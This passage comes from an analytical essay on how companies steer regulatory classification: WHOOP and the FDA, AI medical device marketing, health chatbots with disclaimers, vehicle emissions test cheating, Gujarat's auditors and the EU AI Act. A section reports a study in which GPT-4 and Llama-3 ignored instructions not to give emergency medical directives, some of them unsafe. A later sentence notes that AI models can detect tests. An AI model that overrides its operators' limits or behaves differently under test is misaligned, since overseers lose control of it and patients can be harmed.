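In May 2025 WHOOP, which makes screenless fitness bands, launched a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. After users calibrate it once with an ordinary cuff, the band estimates their blood pressure each morning from heart rate, heart rate variability and blood flow during sleep. SGB Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reports that WHOOP trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and validated it against clinical readings.

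WHOOP had not asked for clearance. It met FDA officials twice in May and wrote to them on 2 June, arguing that the feature encouraged a healthy lifestyle and was therefore not a device. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025) of 14 July rejected that argument. The agency reasoned that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the company calls it. The FDA had already cleared other blood pressure monitors whose labels did not mention diagnosis.

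The FDA cited both wording and design as evidence for its conclusion. WHOOP's website listed the feature as an example of "medical-grade health & performance insights" and stated that higher blood pressure "may be an indicator of poor sleep". The app displayed readings on a green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range. The agency found that WHOOP's disclaimers did not outweigh the design, and cited evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

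The agency also considered the feature too risky for its wellness policy. It argued that a falsely low reading could reassure someone with hypertension, who might then dismiss a high reading at the doctor's office as nerves and go without treatment. The letter contains no finding that WHOOP's estimates were inaccurate.

WHOOP called its blood pressure feature a wellness tool in *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature* and accused the FDA of misreading the Cures Act. It pointed out that disclaimers in the app told members not to use the readings for medical decisions. By mid-August it had refused to disable the feature, according to Bloomberg's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

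In the commentary *WHOOP, There It Is*, medical technology consultant Karow (2026) criticises both the FDA and WHOOP. She argues that if every measurement that can help diagnose a disease made a product a medical device, bathroom scales would be devices too, because weight is associated with obesity. She also objects that the FDA gave no details of how many people were using the blood pressure feature to track hypertension. But she criticises WHOOP for relying too much on disclaimers, and for selling the feature only in its most expensive subscription, alongside functions that the FDA had cleared as medical. Customers could infer from this that the blood pressure readings were medical too.

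### How the rule changed

The FDA revised its wellness policy on 6 January 2026. *General Wellness* (2026) now includes an example very like WHOOP's product: a wristband for assessing activity and recovery that also displays blood pressure. The wristband qualifies as a low-risk wellness product if the company has validated the readings and makes no claim that implies medical use.

| Question | Warning letter, July 2025 | Revised policy, January 2026 |
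|---|---|---|
| Can a blood pressure estimate be a wellness feature? | No, because it is inherently associated with diagnosis | Yes, if the company intends it solely for wellness |
| Is it low-risk? | No, because a wrong reading can delay treatment | Yes, if the sensor is non-invasive and the values are validated |
| What do disclaimers achieve? | Too little to outweigh the design | A statement that the product is not for diagnosis appears in an example that qualifies |
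| What about "medical-grade"? | Quoted from WHOOP's website | Rules out wellness status |

Wellness status depends on more than wording. A product can lose it because of its interface or functions, such as an alarm that calls for specific medical action. A product that pierces the skin is not low-risk, whatever its label. The policy also requires readings to be validated, which an inspector could check against test data.

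Other conditions give companies a reason to tell users less. Suppose a wristband estimates someone's blood pressure at 185/120, a dangerously high reading. Under the new policy, the app may display the numbers and suggest that an evaluation by a health professional could help, but it may not call the reading abnormal or mention hypertension. In *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), the law firm Covington asks how a company could write such a notification without implying that something is wrong. It also notes that companies must validate clinical-looking values but may not advertise clinical accuracy.

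The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026. Its *Closeout Letter* (2026) cites the new policy and changes to the product and its labelling, which it does not specify. Karow had found in January that WHOOP had removed claims of "medical" or "clinical" grade but seemed to have changed little else. The company may have changed more in the following five months. The FDA wrote only that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the modified feature, which leaves open whether the feature is legally a device.

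The WHOOP case is weak evidence of steering through misleading documents. WHOOP told the FDA what the feature did and openly disputed the legal category. Its most doubtful phrase, "medical-grade", made the product sound more medical. The disclaimers might count as avoision, something between legal avoidance and illegal evasion, if WHOOP knew that many members relied on the readings to manage hypertension, but the FDA's letter does not show how many did or what the company knew.

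The case is more useful as evidence about the rules. A broad test let the FDA disregard the disclaimers, but the feature stayed on sale throughout, and the agency changed its policy before taking any further public action. WHOOP benefited from persisting, while Apple and Aktiia had obtained clearance in 2025 for their own hypertension and blood pressure products.

The FDA's reason for changing its mind is less clear. Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) point out in *Blood Pressure Rising* that three weeks before the warning letter, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had told Congress that he wanted all Americans to use wearables. Karow had expected WHOOP's lobbying of Kennedy to fail and concluded that she was wrong. The timing fits successful lobbying, but it also fits a general policy of promoting wearables, which would have helped WHOOP without any lobbying.

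The European Commission could likewise revise its guidelines on high-risk AI without amending the Act. A provider that loses an argument about its system's category may therefore find it worthwhile to keep selling the system and press for a different reading. WHOOP would also have started from a better position in the EU, because under *Brain Products* an authority would first have had to find a medical purpose. The phrase "medical-grade" would probably have been the authority's best evidence of one.

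### Advertised AI and cleared AI

The WHOOP dispute concerned one company, but Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared what companies advertised with what the FDA had cleared across many devices. They screened about 3,500 devices that had received 510(k) clearance between November 2021 and March 2022, selected 119 with significant software components, and checked whether each device's marketing and public clearance summary agreed about its use of AI or machine learning.

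| Result | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent, and both mention AI or a proprietary diagnostic algorithm | 44 | 37.0% |
| Consistent, and neither mentions AI | 52 | 43.7% |
| Contentious: marketing only hints at AI, for example with "smart" | 8 | 6.7% |
| Discrepant: marketing uses AI language that the clearance does not support | 15 | 12.6% |

The overall rate of 12.6% includes 52 devices for which nobody mentioned AI, so no discrepancy was possible. Among the other 67, 15 (22%) had discrepant marketing. One was the NovaGuide 2 ultrasound system, which its maker advertised as having "cutting-edge AI". Its clearance summary mentioned an algorithm but not AI, and the device was missing from the FDA's list of AI-enabled products.

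Clark and colleagues checked whether a technology appeared in both the marketing material and the public summary, so these figures do not measure how many devices were in the wrong risk class or had an undeclared medical use. They did not investigate the reasons for mismatches. A company might have exaggerated its AI to impress hospitals, or described it fully in the confidential application but not in the public summary. The researchers also had trouble obtaining marketing material for some devices because the companies wanted buyers to request a demonstration first.

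The study shows that comparing public documents can reveal contradictions with little effort. The comparison would not have caught a company that kept both documents equally vague, because a device counts as consistent if neither its marketing nor its summary mentions AI.

Even a matching clearance gives a buyer only limited information. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a 2026 census of AI devices the FDA had authorised up to December 2025, found that only three had been tested on patient outcomes. A company that avoids clearance avoids a review of safety and effectiveness, but clearance might not have required a trial showing that patients do better.

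### Chatbots that are "not intended for diagnosis"

General-purpose chatbots have made disclaimers more important, because one product can answer questions about both holiday plans and chest pain. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether written instructions could keep such a model within the limits for unregulated software. Under the FDA guidance they used, software that gives clinicians a specific diagnosis or treatment directive in an emergency counts as a device.

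The researchers told GPT-4 and Llama-3, in versions from May and October 2024, that the FDA had not authorised them and that they must not give such directives. They then presented five emergencies: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. They ran each scenario five times, for 25 answers per model.

When following the instructions would have meant withholding urgent help, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's still gave device-like advice. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance to the instructions did not change those overall rates. None of the final answers to questions about preventive care was device-like.

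That may have been the better outcome for a patient. The researchers judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their sample answers, where Llama-3 recommends aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose. But the rates show that telling a model what it is not for does not ensure that it will comply. The sample was small and the models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots, though the test would be easy to repeat on them.

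Weissman and colleagues explain that the FDA did not regulate these models because most carried disclaimers against medical use. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can draw on users' own medical records, and said it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an opinion piece by two students, argues that such a disclaimer should not be enough to avoid regulation. The students expect people to ask the chatbot about a lingering cough to avoid the cost of a doctor, and they see the lack of safeguards against this as a design choice that shows OpenAI's intent.

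Their argument follows the wording of 21 CFR 801.4 but goes further than the FDA did with WHOOP, whose feature always produced a blood pressure reading. A chatbot produces a diagnosis only if someone asks for one. OpenAI could also reply that explaining a test result is a different purpose from diagnosis. An authority could test that distinction by giving the chatbot symptoms and checking whether it names a likely disease. The revised wellness policy does not directly address chatbots, as Covington notes, so it does not settle the question.

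In the EU, a chatbot is easier to classify if its maker claims that it gives medical advice. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* describes some such products as probably illegal on the EU market, because a specific medical claim makes them medical devices and they have not gone through the required procedures. Makers of general chatbots avoid the claim. According to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, they advise against using the chatbots for clinical decisions, but the public increasingly uses them for this purpose. Neither paper measures how many health apps carry a disclaimer or are placed in too low a risk class.

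A company can also accept classification as a medical device. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* reports that the FDA cleared UpDoc's software for managing type 2 diabetes in December 2025, about three months after the company applied. UpDoc describes it as the first cleared device with a language model that patients use directly. Software with one defined medical purpose can evidently get cleared, although clearance is much harder for an assistant that answers questions about every disease.

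### The cost of outside checks

Rule 11 sends more software to notified bodies, which adds cost and delay. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, reports that an official evaluation of the EU's device rules found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks, regulatory uncertainty and delays in patients' access to devices. According to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*, lawmakers have extended the transition periods several times because notified bodies lacked capacity. Both sources describe the device rules as a whole, so they do not show how much Rule 11 contributes to these problems.

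In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax its medical device rules. In *European Commission Announces Long-Awaited Proposal to Simplify EU Medical Device Regulations* (2025), Covington expects that an amended Rule 11 could let more software into class I, without a notified body, and so reduce the number of medical AI systems that count as high-risk under the AI Act. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* describes the change as modest and predicts that almost all medical software will remain in class IIa or above. If Covington is right, makers would again have a reason to word their software's description so that it falls in class I.

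A notified body can check a description only against what the maker lets it see. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) exploited this for years, filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its approved file. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, announced visits in advance, and PIP staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants.

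PIP's technical file was false, but the company had not worded it to get a lower class. Its implants were in a high class and had an outside assessor. The Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt* (2017) that notified bodies had no general duty under the old law to make unannounced inspections or examine devices, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

The Commission recommended unannounced audits in 2013, and the MDR later made them compulsory at least once every five years. During these audits, the notified body tests samples of the product or of the production process against the technical documentation. An inspector can test software from anywhere, so a surprise visit would be most useful for securing development records and customer support messages before anyone could alter or delete them.

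The amount of fraud such visits prevent is hard to measure, because a company that decides not to cheat leaves no trace. The burden is easier to see, since both sides set aside staff and the manufacturer pays the notified body. Under the December 2025 proposal, notified bodies would carry out unannounced audits only "for-cause", according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). That would save honest companies some disruption. But when a company's paperwork appears to be in order, as PIP's did until the implants began to rupture, an audit that requires grounds for suspicion comes late.

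## Vehicle and factory emissions: passing the test without meeting the limit

Emission rules set numerical limits, such as milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, so an authority can check a manufacturer's figures by measuring. Companies have still found ways to look cleaner than they are. Chrysler designed a car that qualified as a truck under the rules, many carmakers lawfully exploited leeway in the fuel consumption test, and Volkswagen wrote software that detected when its cars were being tested. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who reported on them.

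### A car that counted as a truck

Chrysler's PT Cruiser, which went on sale in 2000, looked and drove like a small family car. CBS News explained that US fuel economy rules required a company's cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon but its light trucks only 20.7. The PT Cruiser qualified as a truck because it had a flat cargo area and seats that folded away (Maynard, 2000, *Chrysler plans to get some mileage out of its PT Cruiser*). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held it to the pollution standards for cars, so it was a truck under the fuel economy rules and a car under the pollution rules. Yew and colleagues, who use the case as a precedent for AI, describe the truck label as a way around the EPA's requirements, but press reports from the time connect it with fuel economy.

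The label helped Chrysler because the fuel economy standard applied to the average of a company's whole fleet. Suppose a company sells 900,000 trucks that average 20.4 mpg, which is below the standard. It then adds 100,000 small vehicles that manage 25 mpg and count as trucks. The rules average fuel use per mile, so the new figure is:

1,000,000 ÷ (900,000 ÷ 20.4 + 100,000 ÷ 25) ≈ 20.8 mpg

The company now meets the truck standard without improving any of its other trucks. If the small vehicles counted as cars, they would pull the car average down, because 25 is less than 27.5.

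Chrysler hid nothing, the government agreed with the label, and anyone could check the floor and the seats. Even so, an analyst told CBS News that the classification would look like "cheating" to the average person. This is a very pure case of avoision because the description was true and the category was legally correct, but the classification worked against the aim of saving fuel.

Regulators responded by changing the definition. WardsAuto's *CAFE Changes Stir Debate* quotes the transportation secretary saying the new rules would "close loopholes", and reports that the PT Cruiser would no longer qualify as a truck. According to the US Department of Energy, two-wheel-drike sport utility vehicles of up to 6,000 pounds also lost their truck status from model year 2011. A cargo van still counts as a truck unless it has rear seats, which make it a car. This distinction is easier to defend because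 a van without rear seats carries goods rather than passengers.

### The gap between official and actual fuel use

In the EU, a car's official CO₂ figure comes from a laboratory test, and a carmaker pays a penalty if its fleet average exceeds its target. The test used until 2017 allowed engineers to lower the figure by pumping up the tyres, running the test near the top of the permitted temperature range, and declaring a value up to 4% below the one they had measured. With the 4% reduction alone, a car that emitted 125 grams per kilometre in the laboratory could have an official figure of 120.

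The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has compared official figures with drivers' actual fuel use since 2012. Its 2017 edition put the average gap at 9% for cars from 2001 and 42% for cars from 2016, according to Wheels Within Wales' *Mileage gap widens between test and true figures*. The ICCT's latest report, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), gives lower figures of 4% and about 37%, based on a German website where drivers log their fuel use. Private cars are overrepresented there, so the researchers consider the estimate conservative. In both reports, the gap widens by about 33 percentage points.

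That growth is better evidence of steering than the gap itself. Some gap will always exist because a gentle laboratory test understates fuel use on the road, and some people drive fast or leave the air conditioning on. These factors can hardly explain why the gap grew so much under the same test. Carmakers probably became better at designing and preparing cars for the test, although the averages don't show how much of the growth came from that and how much came from technologies that happen to save more fuel in a laboratory than on the road.

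Starting in 2017, a more realistic test replaced the old one. The table shows how far actual emissions exceeded the official figure before and after the change.

| Cars | Year of registration | Average gap | Source of actual fuel use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion engine, old test | 2016 | about 37% | Drivers' logs |
| Combustion engine, new test | 2021 | 18% | On-board monitors |
| Combustion engine, new test | 2023 | 19% | On-board monitors |
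| Plug-in hybrid, new test | 2021 | 265% | On-board monitors |
| Plug-in hybrid, new test | 2023 | 401% | On-board monitors |

The first two rows use different data, so the difference between them does not isolate the new test's effect. Drivers' logs alone show a larger improvement, with a gap of 11% to 12% for combustion cars registered between 2021 and 2023. But an earlier ICCT study found a gap of only about 8% for 2018. The new test closed much of the gap, which then began to grow again.

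This affects climate policy because the EU's targets use the official figures. Díaz and colleagues calculate that the official average for new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while estimated emissions on the road fell by 15%. Excluding electric and other zero-emission cars, the official average fell by 16%, but the road average by only 1%.

### Plug-in hybrids and the assumed driver

Plug-in hybrids have a much larger gap because their official figure depends on an assumption about how people drive. A plug-in hybrid can run mainly on its battery or mainly on its engine, so the rules combine the two:

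official CO₂ = *s* × *B* + (1 − *s*) × *E*

Here *s* is the share of distance that the rules assume people drive in battery mode, *B* is the car's emissions in that mode and *E* is its emissions in engine mode. Suppose a car emits nothing in battery mode and 160 grams per kilometre in engine mode. If the rules assume a share of 85%, the official figure is 0.15 × 160 = 24 grams. If the owners drive only 30% of the distance in battery mode, the real figure is 0.70 × 160 = 112 grams, almost five times the official one, even though the car passes the test.

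In practice *B* is not zero either, because the engine can also run in "battery" mode. Öko-Institut's *Regulatory adjustments for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe* (2025) explains that this mode requires a minimum amount of energy from the battery but no minimum distance on electricity alone. The monitors show that plug-in hybrids cover only about 40% of their distance in this mode.

The latest figures are worse. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* gives averages of 145 grams on the road and 24 in official tests for plug-in hybrids registered in 2024, based on monitors in 220,000 vehicles. Transport & Environment campaigns for stricter rules, but it used official data, which the European Environment Agency (2026) published on 3 September. Conventional cars averaged 169 grams, so plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less on average.

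The regulation sets the assumed share, so carmakers did not make a false statement. But they had a reason to sell plug-in hybrids to people who would rarely charge them, because each one lowered the company's official average. The EU has begun to correct the assumption. According to Transport & Environment, the first correction took effect in 2025 for new registrations and in 2026 for existing models, and a second is due in 2027 and 2028. The campaign group reports that the industry association ACEA has been pushing to cancel the 2027 step.

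This is the emissions case most similar to a purpose statement under the AI Act. In both, the law gives a product a favourable status because of how people are supposed to use it, and the maker benefits even if people use it differently.

### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

Volkswagen went much further than exploiting leeway in a test. The English judge Cockerill (2026) describes in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* how Volkswagen's software worked in European cars. It checked whether the car was following the test's fixed driving pattern. While the car was following it, the engine sent more exhaust gas back into the cylinders, which lowers the combustion temperature and so produces less nitrogen oxide (NOx), a pollutant that harms the lungs. Once the car accelerated in a way that did not fit the pattern, typically after a few seconds, the engine switched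 to a road mode with less recirculation and much more NOx, in which the car would have failed the test.

Recirculation has drawbacks, which help explain why a company would reduce it. French experts found that cars with such software emitted up to 3.6 times as much NOx as at approval. They estimated that if the system had worked on the road as it did in the test, the cars would have produced about half as much NOx, but around 5% more CO₂ and some other pollutants.

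Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the problem when the ICCT commissioned them to test three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, on ordinary roads in California using portable measuring equipment. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), by Thompson, Carder and colleagues, reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for NOx and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit except on long climbs. Both Volkswagens passed in a California laboratory, so neither a faulty car nor a lax limit could explain the difference.

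The study showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that made little difference. In September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next diesel models without an explanation, the company admitted installing the test-cheating software. The software was in 11 million vehicles worldwide, and Volkswagen has since paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

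US law requires a manufacturer applying for approval to list and justify every device that can reduce the effectiveness of emission controls. Volkswagen left the switch out of its applications, but they could still look complete to a careful official because a list doesn't show what is missing from it. The omission was unlawful because the law required the full list. If the law had required only a general description of the engine, the omission would have been much harder to punish.

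### When does a calibration become a defeat device?

EU law bans "defeat devices", which it defines as design elements that sense conditions such as temperature or speed to adjust the emission controls, and that make those controls less effective in normal use. Volkswagen's original software was easy to classify as a defeat device. In *CLCV*, a 2020 judgment on what was apparently the same type of engine, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the definition covers software. It also held that a program that improves emission controls during the test is a defeat device even if the same improvement sometimes occurs on the road.

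Manufacturers may use a defeat device if they need it to protect the engine from damage or to keep the vehicle safe. The Court limited this exception to immediate risks of damage that create a hazard while driving, so the gradual clogging or ageing of parts does not justify a device.

A harder case is the "thermal window", a range of outside temperatures within which a car uses its emission controls fully. The car can pass the test without recognising it, because the laboratory is always warm enough for the controls to work fully. In *GSMB Invest* (2022), the Court considered a thermal window in the software that Volkswagen introduced after the scandal to replace its original cheating program. Exhaust gas recirculation worked fully only below 1,000 metres and between 15 and 33 °C, although much of Europe is colder than 15 °C for much of the year. Outside those limits, recirculation could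 fall to zero.

The Court treated this window as a defeat device. It added that a manufacturer cannot justify a device that would have to operate for most of the year. It also said that a device is needed only if no other technical solution existed when the authority approved the car, and that the cost of an alternative does not justify the device.

In England, about 1.6 million owners of diesel cars have sued many manufacturers. The High Court tried the main legal questions using 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. None of the roughly 40 alleged devices was the same as Volkswagen's. In July 2026 the judge, Cockerill, rejected most of the allegations and declined to follow *GSMB Invest*, which postdates Brexit and so does not bind English courts.

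| Question | Court of Justice | English High Court |
|---|---|---|
| Must the device have the purpose of doing better in the test? | No, a temperature window can be enough | Yes |
| Can a carmaker justify a device that runs for most of the year? | No | Yes, if the engine or safety requires it |
| Does an available alternative rule out the exception? | Yes, even if it is expensive | Not automatically; cost can count but will hardly ever decide |

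Cockerill thought both sides had taken extreme positions. If the owners were right, even a tiny, momentary reduction in recirculation at −10 °C would be illegal, and practically every diesel car of the period would contain a prohibited device. Under some manufacturers' arguments, they could have done almost anything as long as the car passed the test. She also objected that the EU Court's test of necessity leads to absurd results, for example if the alternative solution required weekly visits to a garage.

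Her own definition requires a device that senses some feature of the test and "objectively operates with the purpose" of making the controls work better during the test. This definition is based on purpose, but unlike under Article 3(12) of the AI Act, the court infers that purpose from how the software behaves rather than from what the manufacturer writes.

The difference between the two courts affects a great many cars. In 2016 the UK's transport department had found no software like Volkswagen's in other makes, but many of the cars far exceeded the laboratory limits on the road. Manufacturers said they reduced exhaust gas recirculation in cold weather to avoid soot. Much of this could be illegal under the EU Court's approach, but it mostly isn't under the English ruling, because controls that work less well outside the laboratory are illegal only if their purpose is to do better in the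 test.

The High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a summary of the judgment, identifies two strategies that did count as prohibited devices. One controlled coolant temperature in some Mercedes cars, and the company removed it with an update in December 2015. The other controlled fuel injection in some older Peugeot-Citroën models. If a higher court adopted a broader definition, more devices would be illegal, including some in every lead manufacturer's cars, though most allegations would still fail. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) notes that the owners did win one important argument, because the judge recognised a right to claim damages directly from a manufacturer that used a prohibited device.

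In October the judge in the diesel emissions case refused the claimants permission to appeal, so they have to ask the Court of Appeal itself (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). Their lawyers intend to do so (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). The manufacturers want more than £120 million towards their legal costs (Law360, *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*). Mercedes has also argued that even the owners of cars with a prohibited device suffered no loss (Law360, *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*).

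### Road tests, fuel monitors and fuller files

Before the scandal, European rules already required cars in use to keep meeting the limits. But the authorities checked this with the same laboratory test used for approval, so a car that could detect the test would pass again. Repeating a check adds little if the product can detect it, and this problem also arises with AI models.

Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass a test much like the one the West Virginia researchers used, with portable equipment on public roads. Traffic, hills and weather make each trip different, so software cannot simply rely on a known pattern. At first, new diesel models could emit 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometre in this test, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. The permitted multiple later fell to 1.43.

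The German motoring club ADAC reported in 2019 that diesel cars approved under these rules emitted on average 76% less NOx in its own measurements than the previous generation. The road test probably caused much of the drop, because carmakers already had the necessary technology but had not always used it fully. The comparison does not rule out other causes, such as lower prices for that technology or fear of another scandal.

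Fuel monitors record ordinary use rather than a test. Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to store their total fuel consumption and distance travelled. Garages and inspectors read the data out if the owner consents, and some cars send it to the manufacturer wirelessly. The European Environment Agency's latest release has usable data on 9.9 million cars and vans. Manufacturers collect most of this data, which leaves some room for selection. Still, Díaz and colleagues found that the official emissions of cars in an earlier release closely matched those of all new registrations, at least for 2021 and 2022. They discarded about 18% of the records because important details were missing or invalid.

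The gap grew for both combustion cars and plug-in hybrids in the first three years of monitoring data, since carmakers faced no penalty for it. But the monitors have replaced estimates from volunteers with measurements from millions of cars, which gives the EU a basis for correcting its assumptions. By the end of 2026, the European Commission must assess a mechanism that, from 2030, would adjust each manufacturer's results if its gap grows. The ICCT researchers think the data would allow it to start in 2027.

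Authorities also now check whether cars in use match their official CO₂ values. If the values don't match, the authorities must have the certificates corrected, and the Commission accounts for the deviation when calculating the manufacturer's average, according to the European Commission's *Cars and vans*. The manufacturer therefore loses the benefit of an understated figure even if nobody can prove intent to deceive.

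Since 2016, the EU has also addressed the gap in the files by requiring manufacturers seeking approval to submit an "extended documentation package". The package must explain the standard emission strategy and every auxiliary one, meaning any strategy that changes the emission controls under particular conditions. For each auxiliary strategy, the manufacturer must state what triggers it, what it changes and why the car needs it. A thermal window would have to appear in this file, with its temperatures.

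This duty cannot stop a company from leaving out a strategy, as Volkswagen did under similar American rules. But it makes the omission a breach, and it gives engineers a written description to compare with the car. Outsiders benefit less because the package is confidential. The duty's effect on emissions is hard to measure separately, since the EU introduced it at about the same time as the road test. In the English case, Cockerill did not hold the absence of such files against the manufacturers of older cars, because companies write this kind of justification when a rule requires it.

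### Gujarat's auditors

The best evidence on how to make written reports more truthful comes from factories. In 1996, a court in Gujarat set up a scheme that required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer.

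In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They and the regulator randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
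- The auditor received a fixed fee from a common pool, not from the plant, and the fee was higher than plants usually paid.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated some of the measurements. Auditors knew that such back-checks could happen.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of fine dust, but back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Careless measurement doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it would have produced errors in both directions.

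Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Some auditing firms worked for plants in both groups, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore probably came from the change in incentives, not merely from attracting better auditors.

In a final survey that did not rely on the auditors, plants in the new system also had lower average emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator reserved its toughest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations, and a truthful report now made those penalties more likely.

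Because the plants were assigned at random, this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of cars before and after a new rule. But the researchers changed several things together, so we cannot tell from the results how much assigning auditors at random would achieve without the back-checks or the higher fee. The auditors also reported to a regulator with real powers, and more honest reports might not reduce pollution at all where a regulator ignores them.

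### A purpose cannot be measured

The Gujarat back-checks worked because the second engineer measured the same thing as the first. If an auditor reports 140 milligrams of dust per cubic metre and a back-check a few days later finds 300, one of the readings is probably wrong, or the plant has changed something. An AI system's purpose can't be measured this way. Two lawyers can read the same file on a CV tool and disagree in good faith about whether its task is "preparatory". appliedAI could not clearly classify many systems, which suggests that such disagreements would be common. A discrepancy between two assessments of an AI system is therefore much weaker evidence of a false report than one between two chimney readings.

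The West Virginia researchers could also compare their results with a numerical limit. They could see that the cars emitted many times that limit without knowing what Volkswagen intended or how the software worked. Outsiders can similarly test some of what an AI provider writes, such as a claim that the product refuses to rank job applicants. But testing a general document tool cannot show that it is "intended" for purchasing departments.

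Records of actual use come closer to measuring what happens in practice, as fuel monitors do for plug-in hybrids. A log might show that 40% of the documents customers upload to the purchasing tool are CVs. The comparison with cars then fails because, legally, the provider's statement of purpose may still be correct under Article 3(12) even if recruiters use the tool. If a monitor shows that a plug-in hybrid emits six times its official figure, that figure is wrong about the car's emissions on the road, whoever is to blame.

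## What authorities can check, and when under-classification pays

An authority that doubts a provider's classification has to rely on documents, tests of the product and what the provider's staff tell it, because a risk category can't be measured directly. The AI Act gives authorities broad powers to obtain all three, but a provider deciding whether to risk too low a category will also consider how likely authorities are to use those powers. This section's conclusions are predictions based on the text of the law and simple arithmetic, because no authority can reclassify a system before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

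### The procedure for an exempted system

Article 80, which the July 2026 amendments left unchanged, covers systems that a provider has declared not high-risk under Article 6(3). The text on the European Commission's *Article 80* page allows market surveillance authorities to perform "appropriate checks" on these systems, drawing in particular on the EU database. If an authority has "sufficient reason" to consider a system high-risk, it must evaluate the classification. The article does not define "sufficient reason", but an advertisement promising ranked shortlists would presumably be enough if the provider had registered the tool as merely preparatory. Because register entries no longer give the provider's grounds, authorities will often have to find their first reason for suspicion outside the register.

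The authority must base its evaluation on the conditions in Article 6(3) and on the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines therefore carry more weight than their non-binding status suggests, although a provider can still dispute them in court.

If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it must order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and take corrective action, and it may set a deadline. The provider must correct every such system it has supplied anywhere in the EU. If the provider does not act in time, the authority can take provisional measures under Article 79, such as restricting the system or withdrawing it from the market.

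The provider is fined if it misses the deadline or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements.

Suppose the maker of the CV tool has kept the match score but registered the tool as one that "organises applications". The authority requests the exemption assessment, opens an account, uploads ten invented CVs and gets a ranking from best to worst. It concludes that the tool profiles applicants and gives the company three months to comply. If the company meets that deadline, whether it is fined depends on why it chose the wrong category. An email telling staff to avoid the word "ranking" so that the company can skip the conformity assessment would be strong evidence of circumvention. A lawyer's sincere opinion that the task was preparatory would be evidence against it, even if the lawyer was wrong.

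The authority might instead try to fine the company for neglecting a provider's ordinary duties, without proving any motive. But if it could do that, the separate rule on circumvention would have little purpose, so a court may well decide that a provider that made an honest mistake can correct it without a fine. That reading would also help a dishonest provider that was careful about what it put in writing.

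The provider's motive matters only if the classification was wrong. A provider is allowed to design a tool to meet one of the four conditions in Article 6(3) purely to save money, as long as the tool really meets it. The rule on circumvention therefore doesn't cover avoision that keeps to the letter of the Act.

Article 80 also does not cover providers that classify their systems as outside Annex III, so an authority has to rely on its general powers against them. Such a provider may be worse off if caught, because the authority could fine it for neglecting the high-risk duties without proving circumvention. But it is harder to catch, since it has no entry in the register and no assessment to hand over.

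### Documents, data and source code

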